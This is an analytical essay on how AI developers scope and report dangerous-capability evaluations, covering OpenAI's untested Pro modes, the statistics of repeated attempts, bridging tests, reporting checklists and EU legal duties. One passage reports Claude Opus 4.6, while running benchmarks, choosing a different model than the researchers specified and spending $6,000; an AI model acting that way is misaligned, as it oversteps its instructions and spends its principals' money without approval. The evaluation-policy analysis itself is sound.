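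The margin determines how good the reason has to be. If the tested model scores 20% and the threshold is 80%, the developer can be badly wrong about the difference between the models and still reach the right conclusion. At 78%, it can't afford much error at all. And if the developer already applies the stronger safeguards to both models, crossing that threshold changes nothing. (The EU's code of practice has its own version of this argument, for models "similarly safe" to one already assessed.)

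### From o3-pro to GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI has repeatedly made the same kind of stand-in claim about its Pro modes, which use more computation on each answer. The question of how to cover these modes dates to at least December 2024, when Mowshowitz asked OpenAI in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* which results reflected o1 or o1 pro.

OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025. On its developer page, *o3-pro*, OpenAI says the mode "uses more compute to think harder" and lists a price of $20 per million input tokens, against $2 for o3. According to InfoQ (2025), o3-pro beat o3 on a reliability test that requires a model to answer the same question correctly four times in a row. OpenAI didn't publish a separate system card for o3-pro. It said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to o3's system card, where it had placed o3 below its High threshold for biological and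 chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards at the High level.

Customers were paying ten times as much for better answers, so OpenAI needed to say why better answers wouldn't affect the risk ratings. Mowshowitz presumed that the test results would be different and wanted to see "o3-pro on those charts". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results were too similar to justify the time, it should just say that. Such an explanation would take perhaps a paragraph.

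OpenAI supplied roughly that paragraph two months later, with GPT-5. It described the Pro mode as gpt-5-thinking with "parallel test time compute", meaning the system works on an answer along several lines at once. It called its safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for the Pro mode and didn't rerun the tests. It did run its biology tests on Pro, because parallel computation can raise some scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold for biology. It applied High safeguards in both settings.

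This was a good stand-in claim because OpenAI stated the difference, acknowledged that it could matter, and tested again where the margin was thin. The margin was wider in cybersecurity. Pattern Labs, an outside tester, found that gpt-5-thinking solved none of its four hard hacking challenges, and concluded that the model would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

The introductions to later cards left out this explanation. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on December 11, introduced GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking but not GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) appeared on March 5, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, but its introduction names only GPT-5.4 Thinking. The card did warn that its capability results were a lower bound, and that longer runs or different scaffolding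 could reveal more capability. The Pro mode OpenAI was selling may be that kind of scaffolding.

### The criticism of March 2026

Two safety researchers meant to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, but Claude Opus 4.6, which was running the tests for them, chose GPT-5.2 Pro instead and spent $6,000. The scores were noticeably higher than the researchers expected. On the part of the benchmark that covers scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools roughly matched Opus 4.6 with tools, at about 78%. The researchers looked for official results to check this against but couldn't find any.

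After the GPT-5.4 launch, they published a complaint arguing that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI had released it without any public safety evaluations. Their median guess was that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best model for dual-use biology for at least two months, also without public safety evaluations. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of safeguards such as OpenAI's classifiers. They worried about the precedent, and that outsiders would get a false picture of what the best systems could do.

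Readers then pointed the researchers to OpenAI's statements about o3-pro and GPT-5. In a prominent correction, the researchers wrote that the Pro modes were probably the same weights with more computation, that the problem went back at least to o3-pro, and that other people had noticed it before them. They still recommended that a small independent team test such systems soon after release. OpenAI had thought GPT-5's Pro mode worth testing separately on biology, and outsiders could not tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed separate testing too.

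The correction matters because an untested setting is less alarming than an untested model, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. The LAB-Bench result is weak evidence about the effect of the extra computation, since it comes from one unplanned run and the published comparison is with another company's model. Still, OpenAI had previously made an exception for biology, and a surprising biology score is a good reason to want it to do so again. OpenAI may have tested both Pro modes internally without publishing the results.

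### GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra Pro

Seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 launch, OpenAI returned to the GPT-5 approach in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which again calls the standard model's safety results "strong proxies" for the Pro mode. The card says OpenAI tested Pro separately where the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

One exception was a multiple-choice test of the practical know-how behind biological weapons, on which GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. OpenAI later said the test had 60 questions. If it had the same number in April, Pro got 49 right, and one more mistake would have put it at exactly 80%. The 95% interval runs from about 70% to 89%, so the result doesn't establish whether Pro is above or below the baseline. OpenAI didn't have to resolve this uncertainty because it was already treating GPT-5.5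 as High in biology.

On a set of biochemistry problems, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. The gain from GPT-5.5 to Pro was about five times the gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. It was still far below the 30 points at which OpenAI had planned to investigate further, so the conclusion drawn from the standard model also held for Pro, despite the difference in their scores.

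OpenAI also explained that it didn't run its professional-level hacking challenges on Pro because GPT-5.5 had already scored too close to the maximum for them to show any improvement. That is a fair reason to skip a test, but it leaves open how much better Pro is at hacking. OpenAI used separate high-compute tests on real, well-defended software to try to answer the more important question of whether GPT-5.5 had reached the Critical level above High. The model didn't produce a working critical-severity exploit.

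The GPT-6 series raises the question again. In its September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra Pro to customers on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, but the post's benchmark tables have no column for that mode. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention it either. OpenAI has since added appendices to the card on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra, but the change log records none on Astra Pro. OpenAI evidently considered dots different enough to need their own appendix, even though they build on Astra's existing abilities.

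This matters more for some risks than others. OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, which is the highest level, so Pro cannot be rated higher. It rates Astra High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. Extra computation could raise either of those two ratings, so a claim that Astra's results can stand in for Astra Pro's should state how far Astra falls below the next level in each.

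### The case for OpenAI's position

The best argument for relying on the standard model's results is that a Pro mode gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from the standard model. Anyone with access to the standard model can send it the same request many times and keep the best answer, or have another model pick it. If OpenAI has shown that the standard model is safe even when someone builds hostile software around it, OpenAI's own software around the same weights should be safe too. Both modes also have the same refusal training.

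Several of OpenAI's capability tests fit this argument well. GPT-5.5 got credit for a professional hacking challenge if it succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, and for a simulated network if it succeeded at least once in 16. Tests like these already include much of the benefit of a mode that makes several attempts, so rerunning them on Pro might add cost but little information.

The argument is weaker for tests that allow one attempt. OpenAI-Proof Q&A, for example, has 20 research problems that each delayed an OpenAI project by at least a day, and OpenAI grades one attempt at each. GPT-5.5 scored no more than 5.8%, which appears to leave a comfortable margin, but only for single attempts. If attackers can easily make many attempts with the standard model, evaluators should report results for many attempts.

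Being able to build a system also differs in practice from being able to buy it. OpenAI doesn't show API customers the model's raw reasoning, so a version they build themselves has less information for choosing among answers, and a novice might not build one at all.

### What repeated attempts can add

Shared weights would settle the matter only if extra attempts made no difference. In principle, they can make an enormous one. Suppose a mode makes *k* independent attempts at a task, each with probability *p* of success, and always picks out a correct answer if there is one. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of success is:

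1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 30% chance of success per attempt, at least one of eight attempts succeeds about 94% of the time, because 0.7⁸ is about 0.06. Even the 5.8% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A would become 38% over eight attempts.

Real gains are smaller, mainly because tasks differ in difficulty. If a model solves 20 of 100 tasks every time, 20 half the time and 60 never, its average score is 30%. Eight attempts at each task raise that only to about 40%, because repetition can't help with the 60 it never solves. Applying the formula to an average score therefore gives an upper bound.

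OpenAI has published results, including those for SRE-Bench, that show the size of the shortfall. The first two rows come from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on expert-level hacking tasks. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code.

| Model and test | One attempt | At least one success | Formula's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
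| GPT-5.4, expert hacking | 52.4% | 71.4% in 5 attempts | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5, expert hacking | 66.7% | 90.5% in 5 attempts | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 68.7% in 4 attempts | 96.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 99.2% in 4 attempts | more than 99.9% |

The hacking scores have margins of 13 to 20 points either way, so the GPT-5.5 result is consistent with the formula. The results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly fall short of it. Still, gains of 11 to 24 points from four or five attempts are enough to put a model over many thresholds.

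A Pro mode also has to choose one answer to return, whereas in these figures a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Choosing is easy when success is easy to check, as with an exploit that either runs or doesn't. It is much harder with advice on a failed laboratory experiment, which nobody can check without doing the experiment. If the mode found the right answer on 94% of tasks but chose it on only 60% of those, it would succeed on 56% of tasks. Extra computation is therefore likely to help more with hacking than with wet-lab advice, and a developer shouldn't use a small gain on one as evidence about the other.

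The ceiling holds only if the Pro mode does nothing except make separate attempts and choose among them. If it also thinks for longer in each attempt, or lets one attempt build on another, *p* goes up. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its Pro modes to rule this out. Results at several levels of effort can help, because they show whether a score is still climbing at the highest setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots scores this way, as curves over reasoning effort. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, performance was still improving at its limit of 50 million tokens per attempt.

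Repeated attempts can affect refusals too. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request in 1% of attempts, at least one of eight attempts will be harmful about 8% of the time. Whether the customer sees the harmful answer depends on how Pro chooses among the attempts. A selector that rewards detailed, useful answers might favor the harmful one, while a selector that checks for safety might make Pro safer than the standard model. Knowing that the two models share refusal training isn't enough to determine which kind of selector OpenAI has built.

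### A bridging test

When one model's results can plausibly stand in for another's but the margin is uncertain, evaluators can run a *bridging test*, a small test of the untested model to check whether the earlier results apply to it. Suppose Model A scored 62% on its hazard test and its developer requires stronger safeguards at 80%. The evaluators get brief access to Model A Pro and give it 40 new tasks, drawn at random from the large pool used for the original test. Pro solves 31 of them, or 77.5%.

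The 95% interval for Pro runs from about 62% to 88%, so Pro might be no better than the standard model, or it might be well over 80%. This result doesn't establish that Pro also stayed below the threshold, and the evaluators still can't rule out the outcome they were worried about.

A larger sample would help, but less than you might hope. The next table gives the highest score at which the whole 95% interval stays below 80%.

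| Tasks in the sample | Most that Pro can solve | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27 | 67.5% |
| 100 | 72 | 72.0% |
| 200 | 148 | 74.0% |
| 400 | 304 | 76.0% |
| 1,000 | 775 | 77.5% |

If Pro's true success rate on such tasks is 77.5%, the evaluators need about 1,000 tasks to have roughly an even chance of a clear result, and about 2,100 to have a four-in-five chance. Testing on that scale is seldom worthwhile. When the true rate is that close to the threshold, the developer would do better to apply the stronger safeguards and spend the money on something else. A 40-task bridging test is useful mainly when the true score is likely to be far below the threshold, say around 50%.

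Evaluators without access to Pro can still learn about it by running the standard model eight times on each of the original 200 questions. If at least one of the eight answers is correct on no more than 148 questions, a mode that only chooses among eight such attempts should score below 80%. This check works for open-ended answers but not for multiple-choice tests, because eight random guesses at a question with four options will include the right one 90% of the time. Evaluators could also roughly imitate Pro by having a second model pick the best of the eight answers, which would show how much of the possible gain remains when a model has to do the picking.

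For Model A Pro, the evaluators could report the bridging test like this:

- **Shared with the tested model:** weights and refusal training, according to the developer.
- **Different:** Pro makes several attempts in parallel and returns one answer. The developer declined to say how many attempts it makes or how it chooses.
- **Expected effect on this risk:** higher scores. Pro solved 31 of 40 new tasks, and the standard model solved 62% of the original 200.
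- **Margin below the 80% threshold:** not established (95% interval for Pro: 62% to 88%).
- **Decision:** we do not apply Model A's hazard result to Pro. Until someone tests Pro on more tasks, we recommend treating it as above the threshold.

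## Reporting standards that ask for scope

When Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, they asked developers to state a model's version and date. The date was when the model was developed, so it doesn't tell readers when anyone tested it. This omission probably mattered little for a model stored in an unchanged file, but it matters more for a service that the provider can change on any day.

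Several newer standards go further. None of those described here is binding, though some laws impose duties on developers. STREAM is for developers who report tests of dangerous capabilities, and VERSIO-AI is mainly for academics. Two documents from government bodies are for evaluators and developers more generally.

### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues revised the list after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Version 1 covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It isn't sufficient for red teaming or for uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. McCaslin and colleagues expect the criteria would be fairly easy to extend to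 tests of hacking or AI self-improvement.

A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Meeting the stated minimum earns half a point, and full credit usually takes more. A developer gets no credit for details it published outside the report.

Criterion 3(i) is about the model version. To meet the minimum, a developer has to do four things:

1. List the instances of the model used in the tests. An instance might be an early checkpoint, a helpful-only variant or the final release.
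2. Say whether any of them was identical to the version eventually deployed, and label it if so.
3. Say whether each instance had the full set of deployment safeguards or a reduced set.
4. Label every evaluation with the instances used in it. The instances themselves need describing only once.

If the developer tested only earlier or alternative instances, full credit also requires an estimate of how their capabilities differ from the deployed model's.

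The labels alone would have saved Mowshowitz from guessing which checkpoint produced each of o1's results. The estimate is harder, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to make one. A developer can run both versions on a benchmark where scores aren't close to the maximum, but it is enough to describe briefly how the training differed and what effect that might have had.

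OpenAI's later account of o1 would do fairly well by that measure, because OpenAI labeled both versions and described the training between them. xAI's single sentence about a near-final checkpoint of Grok 4 Fast would earn half a point at most, because xAI didn't say how the checkpoint differed from the release.

When a score is near a threshold, STREAM seems too generous in giving full credit for a short description of how the tested and released versions differ. Under STREAM, OpenAI could answer Mowshowitz's main objection to the o1 card with a sentence saying that the difference was small. Rerunning some of the questions on the released version would give readers a result they could check.

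The example answer for this criterion describes an invented model, Apex 2.7, which has a near-final version without safeguards ("Apex 2.7-pre") and a final version with them ("Apex 2.7-post"). Each version has a time stamp accurate to the second, but the example mixes date formats, giving one date as 15/12/2024 and another as 1/20/2025. The date of Apex 2.7-pre, 1/11/2024, could therefore mean January 11 or November 1, either eleven months or six weeks before the final version. "Near-final" suggests November, but spelling out the month would remove the ambiguity.

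Ideally, developers would test a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without them approximates what an attacker gets after a successful jailbreak, and testing with them shows how well they work. Testing only the version without safeguards can understate what the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in two of the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's o1 system card, the version with safeguards scored higher. The training that produces a version without safeguards may sometimes make the model worse at the task.

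Criteria 3(ii) and 3(iii) cover the rest of the configuration. Under 3(ii), developers state which safeguards were active in each test and whether the evaluators tried to get around them. For full credit, they also describe how much effort the evaluators spent, for example in hours, or explain why the evaluators made no attempt. Criterion 3(iii) covers prompts, sampling, tools and scaffolding, with full credit for details such as the temperature and the maximum number of tokens.

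None of the 28 criteria requires a test window. The closest is 6(iv), under which developers report how long the safety team had to consider the results before deployment, so that readers can spot a rushed decision. The example answer also states that all the tests were complete by December 23, 2024, but a developer could get full credit by writing only "about two weeks". Readers would then be unable to match the runs to a snapshot or a service fault.

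### VERSIO-AI

Academics who test a commercial model on legal research or medical diagnosis usually can't see its checkpoints, which makes much of criterion 3(i) of little use to them. Gringras and Salahshoor wrote the VERSIO-AI checklist for studies of this kind. Medical journals already have reporting guidelines for clinical trials and prediction models that involve AI, but none was designed for a study that simply gives a named language model a set of tasks.

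Version 1.2 of the checklist has 13 items in four blocks.

| Block | Items |
|---|---|
| Model identification | 1. Exact identifier; 2. Provider and access method; 3. Window of access or evaluation dates |
| Tier and comparators | 4. Tier and reason for choosing it; 5. Declared capability frame; 6. Comparators, with type and version |
| Configuration | 7. Reasoning mode; 8. Reasoning effort; 9. Tools and retrieval; 10. Scaffolding; 11. Prompting |
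| Evaluation and interpretation | 12. Sampling settings and runs per question; 13. Match between conclusion and evidence |

For Item 1, researchers give the identifier exactly as the provider lists it, such as gpt-5.4-mini. The identifier usually includes the tier, so Item 4 mainly adds the reason for choosing it. For example, researchers might write, "We used the mini model because our grant didn't cover the larger one." Readers then know that a larger model existed and that it wasn't tested in the study.

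The declared capability frame in Item 5 is the researchers' statement of what their results represent: the frontier of AI, a system as people actually use it, or one tier of models. The frame has to fit the model tested. Researchers who test gpt-5.4-mini because their hospital uses it pass Item 5 if they present their results as describing a deployed system, but fail if they present them as showing what frontier AI can do. The item is aimed at papers that test a small model and claim in the abstract that "AI" can't do the task.

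Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers before peer review if certain items are missing, but they have published two different lists of those items. Their paper lists Item 1 (the identifier), Item 5 (the capability frame) and Item 7 (the reasoning mode, for models that have one). The separate specification and its template for journals' submission websites list Item 1 and Item 3 (the evaluation date). They acknowledge that they haven't yet reconciled the two lists.

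The difference would affect which submissions a journal accepted if it adopted the checklist. Suppose one submission gives its identifier, frame and reasoning mode but no dates, and another gives its identifier and dates but draws a conclusion about frontier AI from a mini model. The journal would accept the first and reject the second under the paper's rule, and do the opposite under the specification's rule.

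Neither rule is enough on its own. Read literally, the paper's rule would accept an undated study of chat-latest, which is the exact identifier OpenAI offers but is an alias that OpenAI keeps pointing to new snapshots. The specification's rule would exclude that study but allow the exaggerated conclusions that Gringras and Salahshoor set out to prevent. Journals could require all four items. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that Items 1, 5 and 7 take about 500 characters, or two sentences, and a date window would add perhaps 20 more. The date might also be the item researchers omit most often at first, since fewer than one in five of the papers available to the audit in full text gave one.

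VERSIO-AI is still a proposal. A 60-day comment period came with the September 2026 version of the paper and should have ended by late November. Gringras and Salahshoor expected comments to lead to changes, especially in Items 5 and 12. They would prefer the items to be added to existing medical guidelines and the separate checklist used only for studies that no guideline covers.

### Guidance from government bodies

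The AAIMES Network wants evaluators to report settings such as the temperature and the system and user prompts, so that other people can repeat the test or work out how it relates to their own use. That aim is a sensible way to decide how much detail to give, and it allows a short report on a simple chatbot and a long one on an agent with many tools.

The network also wants evaluators to report a dataset's creation date, because the right answers to some questions change. Its example is a question about who is currently prime minister of Canada. The network doesn't ask for the date of the test itself, although that matters for the same reason. A model with web access could name the current prime minister and lose a point because the answer key is a year old.

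The network describes its advice as consistent with, but broader than, NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations. The network expects more evaluators to use report templates, such as one from CAISI, and warns that templates have to stay flexible.

NIST is also developing a standard for documenting AI models and datasets. In its *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST asked reviewers which parts of its templates should be required and how to fit information about testing into them. The full draft, AI 300-1, followed in July 2026 as *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). NIST invited comments until September 16 and plans to revise the draft and submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. The draft is for voluntary use, so "required" means only that a developer can't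 claim to conform without that information.

The draft's strictest requirement about versions is that the documentation must let readers tell whether a given model is the one it describes. This is a good test because it depends on whether readers can identify the model from its name. "Claude Opus 4" would fail because it could mean either the early snapshot Apollo tested or the model Anthropic released.

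If outsiders can use the model, the more detailed default template only recommends a version identifier and a release date. The equivalent template for datasets requires both. A numbering error suggests that Amironesei and Dunietz may have meant to require them for models too. The model template's section on version information is "conditionally required" and refers readers to fields 1.7.1 and 1.7.3 for the conditions, but 1.7.1 is for a web address and 1.7.3 doesn't exist. The version identifier and release date are in 1.6.1 and 1.6.3.

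The model template requires one version number, that of the documentation. People who quote a revised card, such as GPT-6 Astra's, can use this number to say which edition they read.

The draft's definition of a model causes a bigger problem for scope because it includes only the architecture and weights, and leaves out components such as classifiers that screen the output. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practices for documenting whole systems are less mature, and invite suggestions for widening the definition. Under the current wording, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so a developer could report the hacking scores of one without mentioning the classifiers on the other.

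The template mentions the timing of evaluations only in a field about results that reveal a model's limits. Read literally, it recommends dating those results but not favorable ones.

### What the standards leave out

The next table compares how the four documents treat each part of a scope statement. The last column combines the draft's basic requirements with its default template.

| Part of the scope statement | STREAM | VERSIO-AI | AAIMES Network | AI 300-1 draft |
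|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Yes, and its relation to the deployed version | Yes, as the exact identifier | Yes | Enough to identify the model; version identifier recommended |
| Configuration | Safeguards, prompts, sampling, tools, scaffolding | Access, reasoning, prompts, sampling, tools, scaffolding | Settings and prompts | Evaluation methods recommended; outside classifiers not covered |
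| Test dates | No | Yes | No | Only with results that reveal limits |
| Related models left out | No | Only indirectly, through the choice of tier | No | No |
| Reasons for leaving them out | No | Only the reason for the tier tested | No | No |

All four documents cover the version in some form. They cover omitted models, and the reasons for omitting them, least. VERSIO-AI's Item 4 is a partial exception, but researchers can explain why they chose a tier without listing the others, and the item doesn't cover fine-tunes, unreleased models or private candidates. Coverage of test dates is only slightly better, since one of the four documents treats them as a separate item.

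McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that selective reporting happens. They cite Singh and colleagues on private variants and a case of developers comparing their models with competitors' outdated scores, and add that similar problems might arise in safety testing in future. But STREAM has no criterion that would reveal either practice.

One likely explanation is that it is hard to decide where a list of omitted models should stop. A developer can fully describe the version it tested, but dozens of other models might count as related. Confidentiality is probably another reason, since some omitted models will be secret.

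STREAM doesn't require a developer to explain why it didn't test its own Pro mode, but it handles other omissions well. A developer that gives no human scores for comparison has to explain why, and one example answer says that approval under export controls would have taken 6 to 12 months. A developer that didn't test the model under alternative conditions, such as with different safeguards, has to say so.

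A similar criterion for related models could read like this:

- **Minimum:** The report names the developer's other tiers, modes and versions that were available on the last day of testing, and says which of them the evaluators left out.
- **Full credit:** It also gives the reason for each omission, says whether the results are meant to apply to that model, and states whether the developer had a more capable model in internal use.

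Limiting the list to one developer's available models keeps it short. The question about internal models needs only a yes or no.

Under AI 300-1, anyone can write a profile, a document that adapts the templates to a particular use. A profile can add fields and make optional ones compulsory. A group of evaluators could therefore write one that requires test dates and a list of omitted models, without waiting for a new edition of STREAM. Developers could then claim to conform to the profile.

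### Objections to asking for more

Companies often finish their model reports under pressure to release, so extra reporting work is an obvious concern. McCaslin and colleagues tried not to add much work beyond what a rigorous evaluation already involves. They found that many criteria took only a few sentences when they wrote their own example answers, and they hope a template will save developers time. They also suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best.

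The worry is reasonable for STREAM as a whole. A multiple-choice test with human scores for comparison has to meet 20 of the 28 criteria. Fifteen of these need an answer for each test, and five can be answered once for the whole report. Ten such tests would need 155 answers, although the developer could reuse some of them across tests, such as the descriptions of model versions.

The scope statement is a small part of what these standards ask for, and it uses facts evaluators already have. The system's identifier is in their code, the test dates are in their logs, and they know which models they left out. Only measuring the difference between a checkpoint and the final version takes much work, and STREAM accepts a description of the difference instead.

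Gringras and Salahshoor warn that researchers who can't afford better models may be stuck with older or cheaper ones, and suggest that funders pay for access. These researchers can still state in their reports, at no cost, that they couldn't afford to test a better model.

Developers might also object that a scope statement would reveal trade secrets. The identifier of a public model and the dates of a test are not secret. The existence of an unreleased model could be, and so could a description of what changed between a checkpoint and the release, since it may reveal how the developer trains its models. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend leaving proprietary information out of public documentation, and they expect companies to keep more thorough versions for regulators, business partners and their own staff. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold a detail, but the developer can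 still say that it has withheld one.

Some details are dangerous to publish. A hazard test may contain instructions for making weapons, and a full account of how testers got past the safeguards would help attackers do the same. The AAIMES Network suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer, who needs to know about weaknesses to fix them. The public version can still describe how the evaluators built and checked the dataset. Most of a scope statement, including the snapshot identifier and test date, is safe to publish.

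STREAM addresses both kinds of secrecy through third-party attestation. The developer can leave the sensitive detail out of its report and show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. If the developer discloses this in the report and includes a statement from that body, it loses no credit for the omission.

An attestation's value depends on what the third party did. "The institute received our list of tested checkpoints" shows only that a list exists. "The institute compared the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the deployed weights on March 4, and they matched" shows that the developer tested what it released. The value also depends on the third party's independence, so readers would want to know whether the developer had to approve the attestation, as OpenAI did with METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

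Third-party attestation could also help with secret models. An institute could confirm that it had seen the hazard scores of a developer's unnamed internal model. But unless the institute has access to the company's records, it can't confirm that the list of models is complete.

The most serious objection is that a checklist encourages people to tick boxes. The AAIMES Network itself warns that overly rigid standards can encourage gaming. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For instance, they ask about the experience of the people who wrote a test's questions, rather than whether the report describes how the developer made the test. They also had five people use a late draft of the checklist to score two recent model reports, then clarified the wording.

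This doesn't fully answer the objection. STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a developer can satisfy every criterion with a badly designed test. Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, and McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored one. VERSIO-AI has the same weakness, since a grader sees only what the researchers chose to write. Omitted models are the hardest for any checklist to catch because a private candidate leaves no trace in the report.

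It is easier to hold a developer accountable for a specific statement than for an omission. If a developer writes "we tested one version" and a former employee later reveals that there were 12, the statement was clearly false. But if the report never mentioned the number, the developer can say that readers made their own assumption.

Counting the criteria a report meets can also mislead. The report on the multiple-choice test described above could fail the criterion on model version and still satisfy 19 of the 20 that apply, or 95%, even though it may not reveal what the developer tested. McCaslin and colleagues think a report that falls short on any criterion gives outsiders too little information to scrutinize it. They include half points to recognize honest but incomplete efforts.

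### A complete scope statement

The left column below, read from top to bottom, is a full scope statement of about 160 words for the test of Model A. The right column shows which standard asks for each part. Two parts go beyond what the four documents ask for, except that VERSIO-AI asks about the choice of tier.

| Scope statement | Who asks for it |
|---|---|
| We tested model-a-2026-03-02, the standard tier of Model A and the version released on March 2, 2026. | STREAM 3(i), including the match with the deployed version; VERSIO-AI Items 1 and 4; AAIMES Network; AI 300-1 |
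| We used the developer's API with normal refusal training, no classifiers, high reasoning effort, no tools, no system prompt and default sampling. We made one attempt per question and did not try to bypass refusals. | STREAM 3(i) to 3(iii), though full credit would take more detail and a reason for not trying to bypass refusals; VERSIO-AI Items 2 and 7 to 12; AAIMES Network |
| All runs took place on March 9–13, 2026. | VERSIO-AI Item 3 |
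| We chose the standard tier because it has the most users. Our conclusions apply only to this snapshot and setup. | VERSIO-AI Items 4, 5 and 13 |
| We left out Model A mini (no budget), Model A Pro (the developer declined our request) and the public app (its classifiers change without notice). Pro may score higher. | None, except that VERSIO-AI Item 4 covers the choice of tier |
| The developer told us on March 9 that its staff were using a stronger model, which we could not test. | None |
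| The questions are hazardous, so we have not published them. A government institute has checked that they match our description. | STREAM, on attestation; AAIMES Network, on what to withhold |
| The developer gave us free API access and did not edit this report. | AAIMES Network, on conflicts of interest |

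## Legal duties when a model is new or changed

Voluntary checklists can let developers decide when to write a report, but a law has to specify which models need one. If every change counted as a new model, developers would have to write a report every few weeks, but if none did, a developer could report on one model and later sell something quite different under the same name. In the European Union, the duty to report on a changed model depends mainly on whether the change undermines the developer's argument that the model's risks are acceptable. In California and New York, it depends on whether the developer has "substantially modified" the model, and large developers mostly decide for themselves what that means.

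### The European Model Report

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the European rules for general-purpose models capable enough to pose what the EU calls systemic risk. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's binding law, as its chairs explain in a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. Companies that sign it take on its commitments, but keeping them isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. In a separate chapter on transparency (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to keeping documentation of their general-purpose models up to date.

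Before placing a model on the market, a signatory has to write a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. The Code treats variants with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as versions of one model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would therefore count as one model, as they do in NIST's draft, but under the Code Anthropic would have to explain how their safeguards differ. The report has to include:

- the versions on sale or in use, and how their safeguards and risks differ;
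- how the model differs from the company's other models on the market;
- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with a comparison of scores across versions and settings;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

The last item is useful because the company has to state in advance what would make its report out of date. Test dates aren't on the Code's list, but a company could include them when it describes how it ran its evaluations.

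A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's reasoning. One example in the Code is a material change in the model's capabilities through further training, additional tools or more computation at the time of use. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

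The company must also provide an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities and behavior haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk. Each update needs a version number, a date and a log of changes.

The public sees much less of this than the AI Office does. The Office gets the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them, and can ask for more samples and technical detail. The company publishes only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary gives high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary doesn't have to state which version produced each result, so readers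 could have the same trouble Mowshowitz had with o1, even though the AI Office has that information.

If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report at launch and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report has to justify the release, but it needn't describe the model's versions or give all the evaluation results.

### When a model counts as similarly safe

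In the Code's version of a stand-in claim, a company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for one risk at a time, if it meets three conditions:

1. It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model never scores higher than the reference model by more than a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
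3. It knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase.

The reference model must have gone through a full assessment under the Code or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. Either way, the company has to know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception for older models probably helps small, cheap models most, because new frontier models will usually outscore anything from before July 2025.

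The second condition would be very strict without the allowance for error. Suppose a new model is as capable as the reference model, and the company compares them on five independent benchmarks. The new model is about as likely to score higher as lower on each, so the chance that it doesn't score higher on any of them is about 3% (½⁵). The Code doesn't specify how large a negligible margin can be. It also tells companies to add a wide safety margin for measurement error, which makes the condition harder to meet.

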